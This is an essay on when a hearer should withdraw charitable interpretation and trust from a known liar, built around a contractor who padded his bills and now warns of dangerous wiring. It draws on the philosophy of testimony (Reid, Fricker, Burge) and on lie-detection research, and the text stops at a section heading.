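# Charitable interpretation and known liars: when to withdraw the benefit of the doubt

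## What charitable interpretation assumes and how lying undermines it

Charitable interpretation means reading what other people say as sensible, sincere or well reasoned when their words allow it. Philosophers of language recommend it for making sense of foreign speech, logic textbooks recommend it for reconstructing arguments, and most people practise it daily. It carries little risk with most speakers, but it is harder to know whether to apply it to someone with a history of deceit. Suppose a homeowner has twice caught her contractor padding his bills, once with hours nobody worked and once with cable he never bought. Short of alternatives, she hires him again to mend a kitchen ceiling, and he tells her that the wiring up there is dangerous. Rewiring is expensive, he would get the job, and she knows nothing about wiring.

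Charity toward a speaker involves several assumptions, which everyday accounts tend not to separate. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says in its introduction to the principle that charity starts by assuming the speaker is as informed, intelligent and virtuous as the hearer. A person can be well informed but dishonest, or honest but badly mistaken, so discovering one failing in a speaker does not establish the others.

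### Four assumptions about a speaker

Applied to the contractor's warning, the bundle comes apart as follows.

1. Charity about meaning is the assumption that a speaker's words make sense and fit a mostly coherent set of beliefs. The homeowner takes "dangerous" to mean liable to cause a fire or a shock.
2. Charity about sincerity is the assumption that a speaker believes what they assert. She takes the contractor to think that the wiring really is dangerous.
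3. Charity about competence is the assumption that a speaker is in a position to know what they assert. She takes him to have looked at the cables and to be able to tell good ones from bad.
4. Charity about reasons means reading an argument in a stronger rather than a weaker form where its wording allows both. If he adds, "The insulation is cracked, so it all has to come out," she supplies the premise that cracked insulation can expose a live wire, and not the sillier premise that anything old needs replacing.

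The padded bills don't weaken the case for charity about meaning, because a false invoice deceives only if "twelve hours" on it means twelve hours. They do give the homeowner strong reason to doubt the contractor's sincerity. He twice asserted, for money, something he knew to be untrue, and his remark about the wiring is another assertion with money at stake. The bills give little or no reason to doubt his competence, since he had to know the true count of hours to inflate it. He may be a poor judge of wiring, but the homeowner would learn that from his training or his earlier electrical work, not from his invoices.

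Judging a speaker's reasons depends only partly on trusting him. Whether cracked insulation calls for replacement doesn't depend on who says so, and any electrician can tell her the answer. But only the contractor has seen the insulation, so she has only his word that it is cracked, and the doubt about his sincerity applies to that premise. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, list what a sincere arguer must believe: the conclusion, the premises, and that the premises support the conclusion. They hold that a speaker who lacks these beliefs is still arguing, much as an insincere promise is still a promise. If they are right, a hearer can assess a dishonest man's argument as an argument.

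Charity about reasons also has limits. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Katharina Stevens describes the principle as asking for the stronger reading only where the wording and relevant background information make it plausible. That background presumably includes the speaker's record, in which case the ordinary rule never required anyone to ignore a known liar's past.

The homeowner can rely on the contractor's word alone only if he is both sincere and competent. It is useful to separate these assumptions because doubts about them call for different remedies. If she doubts his honesty, she needs a second opinion from someone who will not profit from the rewiring. If she doubts his skill, she needs someone better trained, and that person's financial interest matters less.

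### Two rules with one name

Philosophers use the phrase "principle of charity" for two different rules, which adds some confusion here. One is a rule for working out what words mean. Aberdein, in *Intellectual Humility and Argumentation*, traces it to a 1959 article by Neil Wilson, who proposed choosing the interpretation of a word that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine widened the idea, arguing that past a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Donald Davidson made it a condition of understanding anyone at all.

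Logic textbooks took up the name in the 1970s for a rule about reconstructing arguments. Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home*, quotes the early versions, which already differ. Stephen Thomas (1973) told students not to classify a passage as an argument if the only argument they could find in it was obviously bad and nothing in the wording signalled reasoning. Michael Scriven (1976) asked for the best possible interpretation, rather than the worst, of whatever one is studying.

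Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, explains that the rule about words addresses a hearer who knows neither the speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs, while the rule about arguments presupposes a shared language and applies to the very beliefs in dispute. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity*, concludes that charity toward arguments applies only once basic understanding is secure. A critic who withholds this charity may be unfair or careless but still knows what the other person said. It would be self-defeating for the homeowner to drop the rule about words, because she has to understand the contractor's warning before she can suspect it. Neither rule settles whether to believe him, since a hearer can understand a claim and put the argument for it in its best form while thinking the claim false.

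### Lying and its neighbours

Doubting someone's sincerity can also mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four parts: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The contractor lied when he billed for twelve hours knowing he had worked eight.

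The definition does not require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. The contractor could likewise invent a fault in wiring that really is faulty, so even if he confessed to making up the danger, that would not show that the ceiling is safe.

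Some philosophers do want to add falsity to the definition. Others want to drop the intention to deceive, because a witness who fears a violent defendant may give false evidence while hoping that nobody believes it, and this looks like lying too. For a hearer the more troublesome dispute is about how firmly a liar must disbelieve the statement. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, imagine a weatherman who knows that the chance of rain is 30 per cent and forecasts rain anyway, to keep the golf course empty for himself. He does not outright believe that it will stay dry. They count him as a liar nonetheless, and replace outright disbelief with a condition on probability. Where Pr(A) is the speaker's own probability for the statement A, a deceptive assertion of A is a lie if

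0 ≤ Pr(A) < 0.5,

and a partial lie if Pr(A) is also above zero. A contractor who thinks there is one chance in five that the wiring is dangerous, and who says flatly that it is, tells a partial lie. Such lies come true fairly often, which gives the liar an excuse when they do not. In their computer simulations an agent tried to work out the bias of a coin from the tosses and from a liar's predictions, and over the longer run partial lies left the agent more confident in falsehoods than outright lies did, because the agent went on trusting the liar for longer. They offer this as a hypothesis for testing, and a coin game is a long way from a kitchen ceiling. Still, it suggests that a hearer may catch the bolder liar sooner.

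Honest error is the reverse of Ibbieta's case, because the speaker believes a statement that is false. If the contractor mistakes an old paint stain for a scorch mark and reports a fire risk, he is wrong but has not lied.

A speaker can also deceive by saying only true things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary misleads John without lying to him, though some philosophers would call this a lie as well. John is deceived partly because he charitably assumes that her reply answers his question, and so infers a "no" that she never said. A hearer who suspects a speaker of misleading can therefore believe what the speaker says and reject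 only the inference.

In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt uses the word "bullshit" to mean speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's "eye is not on the facts at all." His best-known example is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the nation's founders in order to look patriotic. *Deeper into Argumentative Bullshit* (Mukerji and Mannino, 2022) discusses an extension of the idea to arguments, where the speaker does not care about the reasons offered.

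Frankfurt first kept bullshit and lying apart and later accepted that they overlap. The contractor may well belong in the overlap. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) compare two liars. Jerry gets out of a dinner invitation by inventing a dinner with his mother. Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella, tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, which she does not believe. On the view they explore, only Louise is also bullshitting. She would have made the claim to sell the umbrella even if she had believed it, whereas Jerry, if he really had been having dinner with his mother, would have said so because it was true. They propose this view tentatively, and had earlier argued that liars like Louise do not bullshit.

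The contractor seems much like Louise. If he would call the wiring dangerous whatever he found above the ceiling, the homeowner learns nothing about the wiring when he does. The same goes for Jerry's excuse, since his host would have heard about the mother either way. Stokke and Fallis sort speakers by their motives, but a hearer most needs to know whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different.

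Bad faith means acting on reasons other than the ones one presents. Zack Davis, in the online essay *Assume Bad Faith*, gives the example of a soldier who waves a flag of surrender and then fires when the enemy leave their trenches. A uniformed soldier who shoots without such a trick is acting in good faith, however hostile he is, because he looks like what he is. Bad faith doesn't require a false statement about the subject under discussion. A contractor who rightly thinks the wiring is poor acts in bad faith if he claims to raise it out of concern for the children when his real concern is that he needs work, even though he has told no lie about the wiring. A post on the forum LessWrong, *bad faith means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, defends a narrower definition that requires the misrepresentation to be deliberate. The two definitions differ on a salesman who has talked himself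 into believing his own pitch. He is in good faith on the narrower definition, while Davis argues that much apparently unintentional bias works enough like intention to count as bad faith.

### What it means to suspend charity

Someone who says that a liar has forfeited the benefit of the doubt may mean any of four responses. The homeowner could disbelieve the contractor's claim that the wiring is dangerous and conclude that it is safe. She could ignore the claim and keep the opinion of the wiring she already had. She could interpret it less charitably, taking "dangerous" as a salesman's word for "old". Or she could refuse to engage and send him away before he has explained himself.

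People often confuse disbelieving a speaker with ignoring him, and she could lose the house by making that mistake. Trpin and colleagues measure trust on a scale from 0 to 1, with complete distrust at 0 and neither trust nor distrust at 0.5. Ignoring a speaker belongs near the middle of that scale. Believing the opposite of what he says belongs at the bottom, and it means treating his claim that the cables are dangerous as evidence that they are safe. That would be reasonable if he lied every time, but as Trpin and colleagues observe, nobody lies so constantly. It fails completely with a bullshitter, whose statements have no steady relation to the truth. Two padded bills don't come close to justifying it. They may well justify ignoring his word, but she can still have somebody else look at the cables.

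If she reads his words in a worse sense, she withdraws charity about meaning, an assumption that his record did not undermine. This can also backfire, because if she hears "dangerous" as "old", she may agree with a claim he did not make and overlook the one he did.

The homeowner's refusal to engage is a decision about her time, and it need not depend on what she believes about the wiring. In the comments on Davis's essay *Assume Bad Faith*, one reader objected that someone committed to weighing everything an opponent says can be kept busy forever by an opponent who keeps talking, so there must be some way to end the conversation. Another replied that the essay was mostly about what to believe and had not addressed the important question of when to walk away. The homeowner can send the contractor home, decline to hear more about insulation, and call an electrician that afternoon.

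## Whether strangers are owed belief, and what cancels the presumption

The electrician who comes that afternoon is a stranger. He spends ten minutes above the kitchen ceiling and tells the homeowner that the cables are sound. She has no evidence of whether he is honest, and so far she has only his word in place of another man's.

Philosophers call anything a speaker asserts to a hearer as true "testimony", from street directions to sworn evidence. They disagree about whether a hearer needs a reason to believe it, a dispute that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Hume held that people rightly rely on reports only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Reid thought that trust comes before any such observation and does not need its support. His modern successors defend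 a presumptive right to trust, meaning a right to believe a speaker without evidence of trustworthiness unless something counts against doing so.

Having a right to believe strangers is different from owing them belief, although politeness makes the two easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes someone who asks a stranger for directions and then asks somebody else while the stranger watches. The stranger would take offence. The traveller could avoid this by asking the second person out of the stranger's sight, but that would not change whether she needed a second opinion. The arguments below concern what a hearer may reasonably believe, regardless of whether doubt would offend the speaker.

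### Three arguments for trusting strangers

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid wrote that God gave human nature two matching principles. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. Lying goes against this propensity, and Reid compared it to taking medicine, which nobody does for the taste. He wrote of even the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times" (quoted in Diller 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). The principle of credulity is a matching disposition in hearers to believe what other people say. In children it is unlimited until they meet with deceit.

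Reid argued that people are naturally inclined to believe what they are told. Children trust most, and experience makes them more cautious. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would increase as people gained both, so small children would trust least and the wisest adults most. He added that if people waited for proof, they would find reasons to believe hardly a thousandth of what they hear, and nobody could teach a child anything.

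Reid makes a good case that people trust before they have evidence, and that they would be badly off otherwise. But an inborn tendency can lead people astray, so to show that they have a right to trust, he also needs the principle of veracity, which would make the beliefs they form by trusting usually true. His argument then depends on the figure of a hundred truths to one lie, which he had no count to support. He relied on introspection and on the claim that young children invariably tell the truth. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), mentions that the developmental psychologists she asked said children can lie remarkably early. Even if the figure is right, it is an average over everything a person says. The contractor could tell a hundred truths about the weather for every padded bill and still pad most of his bills. Reid's remark that even the worst men lie only under some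 temptation is more useful to a hearer, because it suggests when to expect lies.

Diller credits C. A. J. Coady with doing more than anyone to bring testimony back into philosophy. Coady based his argument against Hume on what it takes to understand a language.

1. If experience shows that reports are mostly true, then experience could have shown that they are mostly false.
2. To discover that, an observer would have to recognise people's reports and know what they mean.
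3. An observer can learn what reports mean only by matching them with the circumstances in which people make them, and the matching works only if most of the reports are true.
4. So nobody could discover a community whose reports were mostly false, because nobody could understand its reports in the first place.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument Davidsonian. It in effect applies charity about meaning to a whole population, which makes it a weak defence of charity about sincerity. Fricker agrees that a language could not survive unlimited lying, since hearers would stop responding to the words in the usual way. But she thinks that a community could lie a great deal before that happened, and that the argument sets no limit on how often any one member lies. A village whose people lied about money but were honest about everything else would still be intelligible.

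Even if Coady is right that most reports are true, the homeowner still has to assess one particular report. Fricker holds that if a significant share of things of some kind lack a property, we shouldn't infer that one of them has it merely because it is of that kind. Also, if the homeowner believes the electrician because most reports are true, she is drawing an inference from a statistic, which the presumptive right was meant to make unnecessary.

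Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), tried to derive the right from the nature of reason, without any premise about how often people lie. His Acceptance Principle holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents as true, provided that it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reduces Burge's argument to two premises and a conclusion:

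1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

Each of these signs can mislead in a particular case. The second premise is open to the objection that a rational person may know the truth and have good reason to hide it. The contractor's bills were intelligible, and padding them was rational enough if he expected to get away with it. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls this the rational deception objection and develops the reply, which goes back to Kant, that lying is never rational. Burge, who raised the objection himself, conceded that lying can serve a liar's interests. He replied that reason also serves to present truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar is in one respect less than fully rational. He thought a hearer may presume that a speaker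 is not serving private interests unless there is some special reason to suspect otherwise.

Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that Burge has found its basis. A thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, yet most of its alarms may be false. Likewise, even if reason has the function of presenting truth, rational speakers might present it only some of the time. Graham also notes that people learn much of what they report by perception, and that by 2003 Burge had given up the view that perception is necessarily reliable. If it isn't, it is hard to see how reports could be. Finally, and most important for a hearer worried about lies, Graham sees a gap between reason's function of supporting truth and the further function of presenting it to other people.

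Defenders of the presumption often liken testimony to eyesight, as Reid did. We believe there is a chair in the room without first demanding proof that our eyes are working. Paul Faulkner objects that people, unlike chairs, can lie. Christopher Green replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that deception can affect eyesight too, since people make fakes. That is true, but fake chairs are rare, and people seldom have anything to gain by showing us one, whereas they may gain by lying to us.

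### Fricker's alternative

Fricker states the right she opposes in general terms. On any occasion a hearer may assume, without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. She finds the following argument for it:

1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer cannot, generally speaking, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
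3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust.
4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker accepts the opening premise and rejects the next one, which she calls the Negative Claim. She thinks it looks plausible only because people confuse two projects. One of them, global reduction, would show that testimony as a whole is reliable without using evidence that itself came from testimony. Fricker agrees that this is hopeless, since everyone learned their language and basic picture of the world by trusting others. Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, illustrates the difficulty with the belief that the earth is round. Someone who tries to support it with textbooks or photographs taken in space is relying on testimony again.

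Local reduction requires much less. The hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker about this statement, and she can use anything else she knows, including what other people have told her, without having to re-establish it first. The homeowner can ring the electrician's previous customers or look up his licence.

Trustworthiness, on Fricker's account, has two parts, which correspond to charity about sincerity and charity about competence. A speaker who asserts P is trustworthy in making that utterance if and only if

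- the utterance is sincere, and
- if the speaker were sincerely to assert P on that occasion, P would be true.

The second condition is hypothetical, so a liar can meet it. The contractor met it when he padded his bills, and failed only the sincerity condition. Fricker also ties the definition to a single utterance rather than to a person's general character, because a hearer can sometimes tell that a particular remark is sincere even though the speaker is very often insincere. On her view, then, some of what a known liar says may still be usable.

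Fricker calls sincerity the default position. A hearer may assume a speaker is sincere without investigating him, as long as she stays alert for signs of duplicity and finds none. Competence is the default only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. So the homeowner may believe the electrician when he gives his name and says where he works, but she needs to know something about his training before she believes what he says about the state of the cables.

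A hearer can also build up a track record for a speaker from statements that she or others have checked and found true or false. This isn't circular, because the checks don't rely on the speaker's own word. A long run of true statements is grounds for trusting the next one, and a run of false ones is grounds for distrust. Still, Fricker ranks a track record alone below understanding why the person speaks as they do. She recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects to be fed every morning until the day its feeder wrings its neck. Similarly, a customer who understands why the contractor padded his bills can predict more than one who has only counted the padded bills.

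Pritchard objects that local reduction postpones the problem. The homeowner's grounds for trusting the electrician will be largely testimony too, since customers wrote the references and officials issued the licence. If each of these needs further support, the chain either goes on forever or becomes circular. Letting beliefs acquired in childhood stand without support would stop it, but Pritchard points out that this grants some testimony the default status that Reid's side wanted. Fricker is content to leave the larger circle alone. She thinks that nobody can properly be asked to justify at once everything they have learned from others, and that the only legitimate question concerns the speaker at hand.

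That seems enough for the homeowner's purposes, though it doesn't quite refute the presumptive right. Fricker describes her paper as half of a refutation. If hearers can often confirm a speaker's trustworthiness, the argument from the Negative Claim fails, but another argument for the right might still succeed.

In ordinary cases the two sides are closer than they sound, because even a hearer who insists on evidence usually has some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what anyone asking for directions already knows: people seldom have a motive to lie about such things, lying is more trouble than telling the truth, and a lie can damage the liar's reputation. Much of this evidence is missing in the contractor's case, because he had a motive to lie and got the next job despite his reputation.

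### What cancels the presumption

Nobody in this debate thinks a known liar keeps the presumption. Reid wrote that people learn from experience to suspect some testimony and disbelieve some. Burge's principle no longer applies when there are stronger reasons for doubt, and Fricker counts a bad record as grounds for distrust. So the homeowner can stop taking the contractor's word without deciding who is right about strangers.

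A speaker's lying does not cancel the presumption until the hearer has evidence of it. As Graham explains Burge's view, a hearer who believes a habitual liar is entitled to do so as long as she has no reason to suspect him. The woman who was cheated over the bills was therefore not unreasonable to believe what she was told until she checked them.

Epistemologists call such evidence a defeater, meaning information that removes the justification for a belief. A defeater either supports the belief's denial or discredits its source. If the homeowner climbs up and finds the cables new and intact, she has evidence that the contractor's warning is false. The padded bills discredit the contractor as a source. They make his word a poor reason to think the wiring is dangerous, even though they are not evidence about the wiring itself.

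Discrediting a source therefore usually leaves a hearer with no evidence from it either way, which is why the homeowner should ignore the contractor's warning rather than infer the opposite. If she had smelled burning, she still has that reason to worry. Pritchard allows that someone who hears a pathological liar assert P may reasonably conclude that P is false, but that conclusion rests on what the hearer has observed of the liar, not on the testimony alone. A few sources are wrong so regularly that their statements are evidence for the opposite, but a hearer needs separate evidence of that regularity.

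Fricker recommends a similar separation when a claim is itself hard to believe. The hearer should first judge how trustworthy the speaker is, then consider how likely the claim is, and then weigh one against the other. A hearer who trusts the speaker less because the claim sounds absurd, and then rejects the claim because the speaker is unreliable, has counted the absurdity twice.

The two camps disagree more seriously about how much it takes to cancel the presumption. Fricker distinguishes definite evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that only raises the question. Two padded bills are definite evidence, at least about the contractor's billing, while a financial interest in the answer only raises the question. If only definite evidence counts, the contractor kept the presumption until the homeowner checked his invoices, however much he stood to earn. If any doubt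 counts, every tradesman who quotes for his own work loses it, and it covers little more than matters such as directions and the time of day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a rule telling hearers to accept testimony "unless" they have special reasons to object risks being empty if nothing limits those reasons. It also says that hearers have special reason to doubt self-serving assertions, which would exclude the contractor's advice about rewiring from the start.

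They also disagree about whether a hearer must look for defeaters or may simply respond to those she comes across. Fricker calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating" because a genuine right would excuse the hearer from assessing the speaker. A hearer who has to keep watching for signs of dishonesty is already assessing him, so in Fricker's view a defender who adds that duty has given up the right.

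Defenders can reply that the right always came with a no-defeater condition, so someone who goes on believing a man she knows to be a liar is breaking their rule. This is a sound defence against the charge of believing known liars, but it works less well for liars nobody has yet caught. Suppose two householders believe the same honest electrician. One would have noticed if he had never looked above the ceiling, and the other would have believed him anyway. Neither meets a warning sign, so under the presumptive right alone both believe reasonably. Fricker would approve only of the attentive one, and most people hiring an electrician would probably agree with her.

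Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson have argued that defenders of the presumption can require attentiveness too. After reviewing their exchange with Fricker, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be about which side gets to use the label. That seems right if both sides ask for the same degree of vigilance. But vigilance may not achieve much. Street describes people's rate of detecting lies as only marginally above chance, and Kourken Michaelian has used findings of this kind against Fricker.

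Appeals to intuition have not settled how much reason a hearer needs to believe a stranger. Jennifer Lackey imagines an alien who drops what looks like a diary, written in English, about events on its home planet. She thinks it would be irresponsible for a reader to simply believe it, because the reader has no reason to suppose that the text really is in English or is not ironic. Defenders of the presumption can answer that the reader may believe it, and that refusing to believe people without cause is also a vice. Few readers will have firm intuitions about alien diaries. The contractor is an easier case because the homeowner has a reason for doubt.

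The disagreement also affects what can restore belief after a lie. If trust is a presumption that evidence cancels, the homeowner may no longer believe the contractor without assessing what he says, and the "unless" clause doesn't specify when she may do so again. On Fricker's view, she was never entitled to believe him that way. He has lost the default of sincerity, at least about money, but the homeowner goes on doing what she should have been doing already, which is asking why he is telling her this and what she can check. She can believe him at once about some things because, as Fricker observes, even a notoriously inaccurate person is likely to be right about whether they have a headache.

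The contractor cannot repair the damage by promising that he is being honest this time. As Reid saw, no sensible person takes a man's own word for his honesty, since doing so already assumes that he is truthful. Reid put more faith in numerous witnesses of good character who have nothing at stake, have had no chance to agree on a story, and could hardly agree by coincidence. He thought the natural authority of a single person's word was slight compared with such evidence. The homeowner could call two more electricians, neither of whom knows the others involved or wants the job. If both side with the contractor against the first electrician, she will believe on their word that the wiring is dangerous. She will then have one confirmed statement from the contractor to weigh against his two padded bills.

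## How well lies can be spotted, and who tells most of them

The homeowner was face to face with the contractor when he warned her about the ceiling, and she may feel that she could have told from his face if he was lying. Fricker relies on something like this ability when she asks hearers to stay alert for signs of duplicity. Psychologists have tested it many times, usually by showing people recordings of strangers and asking which ones are lying.

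Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged honesty without equipment or special training. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised about 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies. The best group in any study reached 73 per cent and the worst 31, but small samples explain much of that spread.

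Bond and DePaulo compared the size of the lie-detection effect with 474 others in social psychology and found that it ranked somewhat above the middle, and they don't conclude that people have no ability at all. But in studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to mistake more truths for lies. The studies seem to differ mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and little in how well they could distinguish lies from truths.

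*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) reviews the likely reasons for such poor results. Liars tend to speak in a slightly higher voice, give fewer details and move their hands less. These differences are small and vary between speakers, and whatever causes them in liars can also cause them in honest people. Hearers look instead for fidgeting and averted eyes, which appear to be unrelated to lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports, from 153 samples, that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A hearer who takes an electrician for a liar because he bumbles has withdrawn charity about his sincerity on evidence that bears, at most, on his competence.

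Bond and DePaulo add that people apply a double standard, regarding their own lies as practical and hardly worth calling lies but picturing other liars as anxious and guilt-ridden. If the contractor thinks of padded hours as normal in his trade, he has no guilt to show. An honest electrician may look worse if he badly wants the homeowner to believe him, since people with a strong motive to be believed seem more deceptive.

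### When lies are rare

In most of the samples that Bond and DePaulo collected, exactly half of the messages were lies. Lies are far rarer in ordinary talk, which changes how well a hearer can spot them by watching. UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024) describes a three-month study in which lies made up 7 per cent of what the participants communicated.

Suppose the homeowner hears 1,000 statements, of which 70 are lies, and judges them as well as the average person in the experiments. She accepts 61 per cent of the 930 honest statements, or 567, and wrongly judges the other 363 to be lies. She catches 33 of the 70 lies. She is therefore right 600 times, whereas she would have been right 930 times if she had believed everything.

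She is least accurate when she calls a statement a lie. Of the 396 statements she calls lies, only 33 are, or about 8 per cent. Before she looked at the speaker, any given statement had a 7 per cent chance of being a lie. The table compares this with a setting in which half of all statements are lies.

| | 7% of statements are lies | 50% of statements are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Watchful hearer's judgements that are right | 60% | 54% |
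| Trusting hearer's judgements that are right | 93% | 50% |
| Statements judged to be lies that are lies | 8% | 55% |
| Statements judged honest that are honest | 94% | 54% |

When half of the statements are lies, watching for lies works slightly better than blind trust. At these detection rates, the two do equally well when about 45 per cent of statements are lies, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation.

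The calculation assumes that the hearer is equally suspicious in both settings. That is doubtful, because people in an experiment know that somebody is lying and have been told to find out who. At home, the homeowner would probably accept more truths and miss more lies, so her results would be closer to those of a hearer who trusts everyone. Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal. She may lose the house if she misses a lie about a fire risk, but may only have to pay for a second visit if she wrongly doubts an honest electrician. If a great deal depends on a claim, she could reasonably check it even when it is very probably honest, but her reason would be the stakes, not the speaker's manner.

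### Michaelian's defence of blind trust

Michaelian uses figures like those in the last row of the table against Fricker. A hearer doesn't form beliefs on the word of a speaker she judges dishonest, so the reliability of her beliefs depends on what proportion of the statements she accepts are honest. That proportion is barely higher for a watchful hearer than for one who accepts everything. Michaelian works with earlier averages, in which people believed 78 per cent of truths and caught 35 per cent of lies. If half of all statements are lies, about 54 per cent of those the watchful hearer accepts are honest, against 50 per cent for the hearer who accepts everything. If 7 per cent are lies, the figures are 94 and 93 per cent.

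The trusting hearer also ends up with more beliefs. In the example above, she accepts all 930 honest statements, while the watchful hearer rejects more than a third of them. Michaelian suggests that people might do better than they do now if they trusted blindly.

Blind trust in his sense means acting on the presumptive right to trust, so evidence the hearer already has still cancels it. She doesn't look for more while the speaker talks. The homeowner could trust the electrician blindly, but not the contractor.

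Michaelian doesn't side with Reid either. He accepts a version of Fricker's claim that hearers need grounds for trust, but denies that they usually get those grounds by watching the speaker. He thinks knowledge must be "sensitive", meaning that the hearer would not have held the belief if it had been false. If the electrician had been lying about the cables, the homeowner would probably have believed him anyway. On this view, she therefore doesn't know that the cables are sound, even if they are and he said so honestly.

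She may come to know it later. If the cables were bad, a fuse would eventually blow, or one of the other electricians would contradict him. Once enough time has passed that she would have discovered a lie, her belief becomes sensitive, even though the belief itself has not changed. Michaelian thinks this happens often enough to preserve a good deal of everyday knowledge. It is most likely with important claims from people the hearer will deal with again, and least likely with trivial remarks from strangers.

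Fricker has a partial answer to Michaelian. He takes monitoring to mean attention to a speaker's voice and manner, as she often does, and his evidence against that kind of monitoring is strong. But she also allows checks such as ringing an electrician's previous customers, and experiments with unfamiliar faces aren't evidence against those.

Recommending blind trust to everybody has a further problem. The calculation treats the share of lies as fixed, but speakers may lie less because they expect hearers to be careful. *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), a reply to a later paper by Michaelian, defends the view that honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If that is right, one customer loses little by trusting blindly while the others check their invoices, but if every customer did so, more contractors would pad their bills. Michaelian has questioned whether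 vigilance detects dishonesty well enough to have this effect. The detection experiments support him when hearers judge by faces, but fear of an audit may still deter a contractor.

### A few people tell most of the lies

The figure of 7 per cent is an average over many speakers, and people differ greatly in how often they lie. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, surveyed 1,000 American adults online in April 2008. Among questions about household products, they asked how many lies each person had told in the past 24 hours. They defined a lie broadly, as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, so Mary's true but misleading remark about Valentino would count.

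Respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, close to the one or two that earlier writers had often quoted. But 60 per cent of respondents reported no lies, while about 5 per cent told half of all the lies and the most prolific 1 per cent told nearly a quarter. Serota and colleagues call the average misleading because it describes neither the typical person nor the heavy liar.

Respondents may have lied about how often they lie. Serota and colleagues expected any such bias to lower the totals, yet their average was no lower than those from most diary studies, in which participants record their lies as they tell them. A few respondents could also have exaggerated the skew by entering large numbers for fun, though the researchers did remove one person who claimed 134 lies in a day. Serota and Levine (2014) found the same pattern in the United Kingdom, and they cite work in which people's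 reports of their own lying correlated with other measures of it.

A one-day survey also makes people look more honest than they are. When Serota and colleagues gave the questions to 225 students, 29 per cent reported no lies in the past day, but 92 per cent had lied within the past week. Lying was also less concentrated, with the most prolific 6 per cent telling 22 per cent of the lies. Nearly everyone lies sometimes, and a few people lie far more than the rest, so the American survey doesn't divide the population into honest people and liars.

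Someone who reports fifteen lies on the day of a survey may also have had an unusual day. In a study published in 2021, Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan separated habits from unusual days by asking 632 people to report their lies every day for 91 days. The participants recorded 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. According to UAB News (2021), roughly three-quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6 per cent averaged more than six. The top 1 per cent averaged 17.

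Stable differences between people explained about 58 per cent of the variation in daily lies, and day-to-day changes within the same person explained the other 42 per cent. The prolific liars varied most, and told few lies on some days. It therefore helps to know who is speaking, but even a heavy liar may be mostly honest on a given day. The study again relied on self-reports, and the researchers recruited participants through university staff who gave course credit, so its figures may not fit older people or tradesmen well.

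The number of lies people tell is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. UW-La Crosse reports that participants described 89 per cent of their lies as little white lies, such as pretending to like a present. They gave personal benefit or gain as the reason for only 9 per cent. Combined with the 7 per cent figure, this would make well under one in a hundred of the things people communicate a lie for gain. The contractor, who may seldom lie except on his invoices, could tell fewer lies than a man who flatters his friends all day but never falsifies an invoice.

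Serota and colleagues speculate that people who lie a great deal probably have an especially honest manner, because people who give themselves away learn to avoid lying. If they are right, listeners catch even fewer lies in daily life than in the laboratory, where researchers choose who will lie. Watching a speaker's face would also work worst with the people who lie most.

The homeowner needs to know which column of the table applies to the man she is talking to. A man who lies for gain on half of his invoices belongs in the right-hand column when he presents one. She can't tell this from how trustworthy he seems, but she can start to find out by checking what he has told her before.

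### Why people believe liars in the first place

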